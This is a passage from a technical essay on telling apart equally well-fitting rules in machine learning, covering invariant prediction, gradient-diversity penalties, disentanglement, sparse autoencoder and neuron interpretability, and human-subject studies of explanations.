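Correlated features need another step, because an irrelevant feature can correlate with the label through a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans assume a known dependency graph, which connects features that are directly related. They hold each feature's neighbours fixed and measure its correlation with the label. The feature is relevant exactly when some correlation remains for at least one setting of its neighbours. After slight random shifts to the features' individual tendencies, their method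 finds the exact junta in polynomial time, provided that k and the number of neighbours per feature grow no faster than log n. If the graph is unknown, we can often estimate it from unlabelled inputs.

### Solvable in principle but too slow in practice

Comparing environments, such as different hospitals or locations, is another way to separate a real relationship from a misleading one. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one place and 70% from another, while the animal's shape is equally informative in both. A rule that works the same way in both places should then use the shape.

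*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments is NP-hard. This holds even with exact correlations instead of estimates, and even when the data are sufficient to identify the correct set. By contrast, finding the best linear predictor for one environment takes only routine algebra.

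Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a related result for finite samples in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They constructed data with one hidden combination of features that predicts the label the same way in every environment, plus a misleading feature whose relationship with the label varies between environments. An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination, and the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any polynomial-time method that closely approximated the combination from as many examples would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is hard. They say this assumption doesn't follow from established hardness results, so their conclusion is less secure than Gu's.

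No amount of computation helps if the environments don't differ. If the misleading feature is W = μY + noise, with the same μ in every environment, its relationship with Y is as constant as that of the true features. Zhou and colleagues proved that even unlimited data isn't enough to tell the two apart. For example, photographs from ten farms would leave the same ambiguity as photographs from one if the cows were always on grass.

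When environments do differ, the amount of difference matters. Under further assumptions, including that the differences affect every misleading direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of dimensions in the stable part, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the misleading relationships vary. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed.

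Simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, showed a similar pattern. As γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, the method went from finding 20% of the stable features, the same as guessing, to finding all of them. In another comparison, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share found from 70% to 100%. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It was practical here because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20, and these simulations were not the provably hard cases.

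Extra structure can make fast recovery possible. For example, Zhou and colleagues show that it is enough for the stable and misleading features to be uncorrelated within each environment, since we can then test them one at a time. For ordinary linear regression, *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) allows any correlations between features but assumes that the relevant ones are a random subset. That assumption would be hard to justify for genes, since those that affect a disease often belong to the same process.

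### Choosing the inputs

The problem is much easier if we can choose inputs and observe their labels. We can then learn a k-junta, a rule that depends on at most k of its n input bits, in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, according to Servedio's survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). To find one relevant bit, take two inputs with different labels and, in one of them, change half of the bits in which they differ. The new input must have a different label from one of the original two, so we keep that pair and repeat. With 1,000 bits, about ten steps lead to two inputs that differ in a single bit and have different labels, which proves that the rule depends on that bit.

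A trained model accepts any input, so we can run this search on it directly, no matter how entangled the features were in its training data. To do the same for the rules that fit the data, we would need labels for new cases, such as patients with high creatinine and normal blood urea nitrogen. Those cases may be rare, and we may have no safe way to create them.

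## Can a learned representation separate the features first?

Selecting individual pixels is a poor way to separate rules about the objects in an image. Suppose each image shows one shape, and one rule depends on the shape's horizontal position while another depends on its size. Both rules depend on many pixels, and mostly the same ones, because moving the shape and enlarging it can change the same pixels. Selecting a set of pixels therefore can't isolate either rule. If we first computed position and size from the pixels, each rule would depend on one number, and feature selection could separate them.

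### Two ways that pixels go wrong

Penalising networks for having similar gradients doesn't solve the problem, because networks can avoid the penalty without learning different rules. Ross and colleagues' 2018 paper describes two such failures.

The first involves pixels that never vary, such as those in the black corners of handwritten digit images. Suppose two networks compute the same digit rule, and their shared gradient has length 1. We now add K times one constant pixel to the first network's output, and K times a different constant pixel to the second's. The cosine between their gradients falls from 1 to

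1 / (1 + K²)

With K = 10, it is about 0.01, so the gradients are almost perpendicular. But the added pixels are always 0, so both networks give the same outputs as before on every real image. Ross and colleagues saw this happen when convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits put enormous gradients on pixels that never changed.

The second failure, which Teney and colleagues later found in their collages, is that the networks divide the useful pixels between them. For example, one network can use the odd columns of an image and another the even columns. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so both networks respond to the same digit even though their rules share no pixels.

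Both failures arise because the penalty counts changes that never occur in real images. In their later paper on ensembles, Ross and colleagues propose measuring each gradient only along the directions in which real inputs vary. If those directions at a given input are t₁, …, t_k, they replace the gradient ∇f with

(∇f · t₁, …, ∇f · t_k)

and compute the cosine from these numbers. A constant pixel has a zero in every direction t, so its gradient no longer counts. For two neighbouring pixels that always have equal brightness, the only direction is (1, 1)/√2. A network that reads the first pixel has gradient (1, 0), and one that reads the second has gradient (0, 1). Both become 1/√2, so their cosine rises from 0 to 1 and the penalty treats the networks as identical.

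Ross and colleagues tried this on points from a curved surface in three-dimensional space. The ordinary penalty barely changed the networks' boundaries on the surface, while the corrected penalty made them as different as possible. They knew the surface's exact directions in that test, but we would have to estimate them for photographs.

### Selecting among latent variables

The other remedy is to replace the pixels before training any classifier. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. After training the autoencoder, we keep the encoder fixed, train classifiers on the latent variables, and apply the gradient penalty to them instead of to the pixels.

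If each latent variable matches one meaningful factor, such as size, then finding disjoint rules becomes ordinary feature selection. Ross and colleagues expect their penalty to also work when the latent variables are a conformal transformation of the factors. Such a transformation can bend and stretch space but preserves angles, so perpendicular gradients stay perpendicular.

The curved coordinates that would separate the quadratic pair are an example, because the transformation from (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy) preserves angles everywhere except at the origin.

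### Size and position in dSprites

Ross and colleagues tested latent variables on dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 images that each show a simple shape. Five independent factors determine each image: shape, scale, rotation, x-position and y-position. The team trained a β-VAE on the full set without labels. This type of autoencoder has an adjustable penalty that pulls its latent variables towards independent normal distributions. The learned variables separated x-position from y-position, but they mixed both with scale and also appeared to mix scale with shape.

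For the labelled data, the team kept only images whose scale, x-position and y-position were all above their medians or all below them, and gave each group its own label. Any one of the three factors therefore predicted every label. The team reports that this excluded about seven eighths of the images, but it should exclude only three quarters if the factors are independent.

They then used the gradient penalty to train three classifiers together on the latent variables, and tested them on 10,000 held-out images from the full set. An ordinary classifier beat chance on all three factors but did not fully learn any of them. For comparison, a majority vote among the three rules would match each rule on 75% of images.

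With the penalty, two of the classifiers recovered the x-position and y-position rules almost perfectly. The third predicted scale much better than the ordinary classifier did, but less accurately than the other two predicted position. It also misclassified some of the training images.

A rule is harder to recover when the latent variables mix the factors, as a simplified example shows. Let the factors be position p and scale s, and the latent variables a = p and b = s + p/2. In the latent variables, the position rule has gradient (1, 0), and the scale rule, b − a/2 > 0, has gradient (−½, 1). The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.2, so the penalty discourages the correct pair of rules. A network can reduce the penalty by moving away from the true scale rule, but it loses some accuracy.

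Even so, each classifier responded mainly to one factor, so together they separated the factors better than the latent variables did. But the autoencoder had the important advantage of training on images outside the agreement region, such as large shapes on the left. If it had been trained only on the labelled images, size and position would have varied together, and it would have been less likely to represent them separately.

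### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee separation

A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one latent variable. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can reliably separate the factors from unlabelled data alone. They showed that two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new factors that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones.

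For two factors u₁ and u₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can construct such a replacement in three steps:

1. Convert each factor to a standard normal variable: n₁ = Φ⁻¹(u₁) and n₂ = Φ⁻¹(u₂), where Φ(n) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below n.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees: m₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and m₂ = (n₁ − n₂)/√2.
3. Convert back: v₁ = Φ(m₁) and v₂ = Φ(m₂).

Rotating a pair of independent standard normal variables gives another such pair, so v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, just like u₁ and u₂. But each depends on both original factors. For example, when u₁ = 0.9 and u₂ = 0.5, v₁ and v₂ are both about 0.82. If we lower u₁ to 0.5 and keep u₂ fixed, both fall to 0.5.

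Each step is reversible, so we can compute u from v and then produce the same image as before. The true factors could therefore be either u or v, since both produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. A method that uses only images must return the same latent variables in either case. If these variables separate u₁ from u₂, they mix v₁ and v₂.

Separation may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have, and that a model may naturally favour the right solution. The dSprites autoencoder did separate the two positions from each other.

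However, Locatello and colleagues found that how well a model separates the factors depends heavily on chance. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

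### Assumptions that can restore it

Locatello and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra information that could help: interacting with the system that produces the data, knowing which examples belong together, and observing changes over time. In the example above, different assumptions would let us distinguish u from v.

**Interventions.** Suppose we can change one factor at a time and compare the images before and after. Changing u₁ alone changes both v₁ and v₂. If we require every such change to affect only one latent variable, we exclude v. With enough of these comparisons, we also exclude every other smooth mixture, even if we don't know which factor changed.

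**Several environments.** Suppose n₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, while n₂ has variance 1 in both. The rotated variables m₁ and m₂ are uncorrelated in the first environment but have correlation (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6 in the second. Requiring the latent variables to be independent in both environments therefore excludes this rotation. Excluding curved mixtures requires more variation between environments.

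**Sparse dependence.** Suppose one outcome depends only on u₁ and another only on u₂. Predicting each outcome takes one variable in the original representation but two in the mixed one, so we can choose the representation that needs the fewest variables per outcome.

Interventions and environments supply new evidence, whereas sparse dependence is partly an assumption. If the outcomes depended on mixtures of u₁ and u₂, preferring sparsity would lead us to the wrong factors. Disjointness carries the same risk when the training data has a gap.

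### Sparse autoencoders

Language models also process information in a form that doesn't divide neatly into meaningful features. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit, or neuron, in the layer. Anthropic (2023) explains that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

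A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these meanings by using many more latent variables than there are activations, with only a few active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many. Their autoencoders write an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + error

Here each vᵢ is a fixed direction and a candidate feature, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the strengths fᵢ(x), so most of them are zero for any particular text. The penalty adds an assumption of the kind that Locatello's theorem requires. Mixing the features by rotation would usually make many more of them active at once and raise the penalty.

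The assumption may be wrong, and the reconstruction is imperfect. In the model that Marks and colleagues studied, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders can also find sparse features in networks with random weights, so finding such features doesn't prove that the model learned to use them.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested whether people could select among these features to change which rule a classifier uses. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a gender rule and a profession rule each fitted every example.

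The team trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It predicted profession with 61.9% accuracy, but its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, so it relied mainly on gender.

They then found 67 sparse autoencoder features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

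They next retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed. Accuracy rose to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is a form of select-and-delete in which a person decides what to delete. The biased data could not show which rule was about profession, so a person had to supply that information by judging the features.

The same approach failed with individual neurons, because the team could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that more specialised autoencoders raised accuracy by 1.7% over the original method by finding features that the general ones had missed.

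### Results on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty to predict the label from the features, and ranked features by their coefficients instead of measuring each feature's effect on the model. They then removed the features they judged to be about gender. The table shows accuracy on profession in the balanced data.

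| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Marks: features removed | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Marks: removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Yin: features removed | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Yin: removed, then retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Classifier on a few sparse features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Classifier on named concepts | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
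| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

On the two Gemma models, removing features without retraining did much worse than the simpler methods. The classifiers' answers no longer tracked gender, but the classifiers weren't good at recognising professions. After retraining, both removal methods performed about as well as training on balanced data. So the remaining features were enough to identify professions accurately, but the original classifiers had not learned to use them fully.

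The main advantage of Yin's method is speed. On Gemma-2-9B, it selected the features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 seconds for the method of Marks and colleagues. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting the features.

A small set of features can identify a concept without containing all the information about it. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searches an image generator for the smallest set of sparse features that identifies a concept, such as horses, at least 95% as accurately as all the features. The concept may still be detectable through other features after these are removed, so Baker checks the removal with a second classifier that reads the original activations. Later layers of the generator can also restore the concept. Information can likewise remain after select-and-delete when measurements are correlated.

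### Do we need the autoencoder?

If individual neurons already had clear meanings, we could select among them directly, without training an autoencoder or losing information in its reconstruction. In 2026, several studies suggested that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This seems to contradict Marks and colleagues, who needed fewer than 100 features to explain most of a model's performance on a grammar task but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The results may differ partly because the two teams defined "neuron" differently. Arora and colleagues studied the units inside the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word separately. Marks and colleagues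 used the term for any single activation, including those that carry information between layers.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for mixed neurons, and that the last layer of Inception v1 was hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in model size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

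Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay is offered as a working hypothesis, and some researchers are sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

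*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study by Anthropic researchers, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, by promoting the name John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

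### What selecting neurons could achieve

A neuron with one clear effect can still belong to several rules. Removing the John neuron to change how a model answers questions about the Gospels could also change its answers about password cracking. Rules that share a feature present the same difficulty, and a clearer description of the neuron doesn't solve it.

One rule may also use many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent related concepts. A person could therefore recognise the relevant neurons but might have to select many of them.

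That number appears to grow with the size of the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and possible for people to describe concisely. Their sparsity figures came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23. Each test kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) and measured how many the model needed to stay within 2.9% of its original loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold.

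In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed models' behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

These tests measured detection and control, not whether the selected neurons formed separate rules. A more direct test would repeat the professor and nurse experiment with neurons from inside the MLP blocks. People would try to identify and remove the gender neurons, then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. If the retrained classifier predicted profession accurately, selecting neurons would have separated the two rules without an autoencoder.

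## Are the separated rules easier to understand, and how is one chosen?

In their 2018 paper, Ross and colleagues argue that a combination of rules is probably harder to understand than any one rule alone. They also suggest that an expert who sees the rules separately can choose the one most likely to work on new cases. They tested neither idea on people and left user studies to future work.

### What makes a mixture harder to understand?

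If a model outputs the majority vote of three disjoint rules, changing one rule's answer changes the output only when the other two disagree. To say how a blood measurement affects the prediction, we therefore need the patient's values for the features in all three rules, whereas with a single rule we need only the values for that rule's features.

Some mixtures are still easy to read. The rule x + y > 0 is barely longer than x > 0, and a reader comparing x > 0 with y > 0 has to read two rules instead of one.

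Researchers often take a small number of features as a sign that a rule is easy to understand, but a short rule can still mislead. A rule that detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain uses one simple feature of the image but fails on untreated patients. A network that recognises a cat from 51 scattered pixels uses few features, but they mean nothing to a person.

A compact explanation can also hide that there are two rules. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), an Oregon State University team's review of its own work, describes a method that condensed a bird classifier into a few learned features. For downy woodpeckers, one of these features responded to the red spot on the male's head but to a different area on females. Each cue was enough to identify the species, so the most compact explanation merged them into one feature that responded to either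 cue.

### Do people understand smaller models better?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that researchers commonly judge whether a model is understandable by looking at it themselves. For example, in *Learning Ensembles of Interpretable Simple Structure*, Arwade and Olafsson (2025) divide the cases into groups and fit a simple model to each. They present the resulting boundaries as easier to interpret than a neural network's because they are visibly simpler.

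In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could read its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

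In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. This supports the idea that a rule with fewer features is easier to understand. But these participants followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

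Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could read the formula corrected this less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone choosing between separated rules has to notice where each one goes wrong, and a short formula didn't help people notice mistakes in these experiments.

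Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity matter. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. New concepts that readers had to learn affected performance more than repeated terms did. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each new concept added about 8 seconds to response time in one setting and 5 seconds in the other, while accuracy changed much less.

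Counting features does not measure the extra work needed to understand a rule that uses latent variables. A rule based on one latent variable has only one feature, but the reader must first learn what that variable represents.

### Separated rules in intensive care

In their paper on ensembles, Ross and colleagues showed separated networks to doctors. The networks used laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographic details from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The full data set had 1,053,490 records, and the team also trained networks on only 1,000.

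The table gives the AUC for the combined predictions of each group of networks. Bagging trains each network on a different random sample of the data, and AdaBoost gives more weight to cases that earlier networks got wrong. Negative correlation learning and amended cross-entropy penalise networks for making similar predictions.

| Method | 1,000 training cases | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | 0.684 | 0.750 |
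| Bagging | 0.690 | 0.751 |
| AdaBoost | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Amended cross-entropy | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.697 | 0.753 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.711 | 0.750 |

The gradient penalty gave the best predictions with 1,000 training cases, but it did no better than random restarts with the full data, where validation consistently selected the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suggest that more rules fit a small data set, so ordinary networks all give the same predictions for unfamiliar cases.

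The gain with 1,000 cases came from combining the networks, usually 13 of them. The average of these networks' gradients resembled the gradients of a network trained on the full data. The separated networks therefore predicted well as a group, but this doesn't show that any one of them was a better rule.

In ordinary networks, higher creatinine tended to lower the predicted risk of death. This confused the clinicians, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure and they would expect it to raise the risk. In the same networks, higher blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure, raised the predicted risk as expected.

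Correlated features can produce this pattern even in a linear model. Suppose creatinine and urea nitrogen have a correlation of r, and their correlations with death are c and u. If we put all the variables on a common scale and fit a linear model with both measurements, the weight on creatinine is

(c − r·u) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.7, c = 0.15 and u = 0.30, the weight on creatinine is (0.15 − 0.21)/0.51, or about −0.12. It would be +0.15 if creatinine were the only feature. The sign changes because urea nitrogen already accounts for the kidney failure, and the weight on creatinine describes only how risk varies among patients with the same urea nitrogen.

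When the team trained two networks with the gradient penalty, creatinine regained its positive effect in one of them. The two networks roughly divided the other main features between them. The clinicians found that each network made more sense on its own, and they could tell from the differences between the two which measurements were signs of the same condition.

However, the negative weight was not necessarily a mistake. Muscle produces creatinine, so among patients with the same urea nitrogen, a low value may indicate frailty. The separated network shows something different, which is what creatinine indicates when another network uses most of the overlapping information. It doesn't change the ordinary network, which did lower its predicted risk as creatinine rose.

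This is the best evidence that separated rules help experts, but it is weak. The team discussed the networks with only two intensive-care clinicians and didn't measure whether the clinicians understood one set better than another. Doctors already knew the main insight, and a table of correlations between the features would probably have revealed it too.

### Do several explanations help people?

Larger user studies have compared one explanation with several, but most explain a fixed model or compare models that share features. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. They report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image from their widest search. But in their own breakdown, 79% of images have only one such set and 15% have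 two, which implies an average nearer 1.2.

They then drew a graph for each image that starts from a few of these sets and shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed one at a time. In a test of these graphs, 60 engineering students each answered ten questions. For each question, they saw two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and had to say which one the network would classify more confidently. One of the three groups of students saw the graphs, and the other two saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to the network.

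| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Graph of several explanations | 8.6 |
| Heatmap (I-GOS) | 5.4 |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps hardly helped. Students with graphs took longer, but they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Another group of students saw only the sufficient sets and scored significantly lower than students who saw the full graph. The full graph also shows the network's confidence for partly hidden versions of the same photograph, which is very close to what the questions asked. The study therefore shows that people can use this extra information, but not that several reasons are easier to understand than one.

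At least this study measured what people could predict, which is more reliable than asking whether they trust an explanation. In many of the Oregon State team's user studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust without improving their ability to predict the network's output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 participants tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a linear model that was 87% accurate overall. Some also saw a neural network's opposite prediction and the words that supported it; this network was 79% accurate. The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the models disagreed, and the linear model was wrong on eight of them.

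People who saw both sides accepted significantly fewer of the wrong predictions than people who saw only the linear model's explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw the linear model's own evidence for and against its prediction, so the effect did not come just from seeing more words. But their overall accuracy did not change significantly, so seeing a second model made people more sceptical without making them better at deciding which model to believe. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, they rejected one more correct prediction for each additional wrong one they rejected.

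People also differ in which models they find helpful. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, prepared 92 models that predicted demand for rental bicycles about equally well. The models differed in how many features they used and how much detail their graphs showed. A program used participants' ratings to choose a model for each of 53 people, and it chose 44 different models in total. Another 55 people received a model at random.

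Each participant then wrote five business insights based on their model. On a six-point quality scale, the insights averaged 1.82 when participants had chosen their model and 1.88 when it was random, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants had clear preferences, but getting a model they preferred did not improve their insights. The experiment may have been too easy, since the models had at most five features and most insights only described the graphs.

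None of these experiments gave one group a mixed rule and another group the separate rules it combines. The experiment with the two-feature apartment model comes closest, and it suggests that separated rules would be easier to predict but not to correct.

### Choosing with expert knowledge

When several rules fit the data equally well, we need other information to choose between them. *Position* (2024), an essay on the uses of explanation, suggests choosing models that are robust, agree with existing knowledge of the field or reduce discrimination. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that showing people a set of good models would let them use their own knowledge, which is hard when an algorithm returns only one.

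An expert can choose between the rules when they can recognise what distinguishes them. In the test with professors and nurses, people could see that some features were about gender and remove them. Similarly, a radiologist would reject a rule based on the chest drain. But an expert has little reason to prefer urea nitrogen to creatinine, since both are legitimate signs of kidney failure.

An expert may also choose a rule because it confirms what they already believe. A network in which creatinine has the expected sign is more reassuring, but not necessarily more accurate. Expert judgement is most useful for excluding rules that couldn't work outside the training data. We need new evidence to choose among the plausible rules that remain.

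### Choosing with new labels

The most direct evidence for choosing between rules is the correct label for an input on which they disagree. DivDis, introduced in 2022, can use such labels in a second step. After several networks are trained, the unlabelled inputs where their predictions differ most are labelled, and the network that gets the most right is kept. D-BAT trains networks to make opposite predictions, so where this succeeds, one correct label is enough to tell two networks apart.

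Suppose we have four rules, one of which is right, and each wrong rule matches a new label half the time. The probability that a particular wrong rule matches all of n labels is then 1/2ⁿ. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the probability that all three wrong rules have failed at least once is

(1 − 1/2ⁿ)³

The probability of eliminating all three wrong rules is about 91% after five labels and 95.4% after six. This hardly depends on the rules being independent of one another. Even if they aren't, the chance that at least one wrong rule survives six labels is at most 3/64, or 4.7%, so the probability of eliminating all three is at least 95.3%. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of rules, and fifteen are enough to eliminate 1,000 wrong rules with the same confidence.

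Choosing the inputs carefully reduces the number further. If we find an input for which two rules output 1 and the other two output 0, its label eliminates two rules. The label of a second input, for which the remaining two rules differ, leaves only one.

Choosing inputs matters more when the rules are similar. When a gap in the data allowed both x > 0 and a rule tilted by 15°, the two disagreed on only a twelfth of all directions. With inputs in random directions, we would need 35 labels to eliminate the wrong rule with 95% probability. If we choose an input between the two boundaries, one label is enough.

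However, we may not find such inputs in data from the original source. Reingold and colleagues note that two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. If each is wrong on 2% of cases, they disagree on at most 4%, so we would need to examine at least 25 cases on average to find one disagreement.

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, eliminating a rule after its first mismatch would discard the correct rule within six labels about 47% of the time. Collecting more labels and counting each rule's matches works better. With 30 labels, the correct rule should match about 27 and a wrong one about 15.

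People may not be able to supply good labels. Earlier research found that people working alone labeled at most 62% of the hotel reviews correctly. At that accuracy, even if people's mistakes were independent, we would need labels for about 45 reviews on which two rules disagree to have a 95% probability that the better rule matches more of the labels.

Choosing accurately also can't make up for a poor set of rules. Later tests by Benoit and colleagues showed that DivDis and D-BAT can produce poor sets when the unlabelled data don't suit them.

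We can also keep all the rules. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) proposes using several equally accurate medical models, automating only the cases on which they largely agree and sending the rest to experts. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it could create a lot of work for the experts if new patients differ from the training data. For example, four rules with independent, evenly split answers would all agree on only one case in eight.

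### When none of the recovered rules is right

A method that always returns the best-scoring rule will return one even if all of them are wrong. Labelling only the cases where rules disagree can hide this problem, because when two rules give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be right about that case and so appears to succeed. In the example with four rules, two well-chosen labels leave exactly one rule whether or not any of the four is correct.

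Suppose the true rule is x + y > 0 and we have recovered x > 0 and y > 0 from the axis-aligned data. The recovered rules disagree when x and y have opposite signs. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, each rule is right in half of these cases. If the labels split about evenly between the two rules, that would be a warning that neither is correct. In this case, the mixture that ordinary training tends to find would be closer to the true rule than either separated rule.

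To check the chosen rule, we need to label a random sample of new inputs, including some on which all the recovered rules agree. If the rule gets 29 in a row right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below 10%. Agreement between the rules can't replace this check, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

If every rule fails, we can add the newly labelled examples to the training data and search again. The examples the old rules got wrong are especially useful because they exclude those rules from the next search. But if the true rule depends on something nobody measured, no subset of the available features will recover it.
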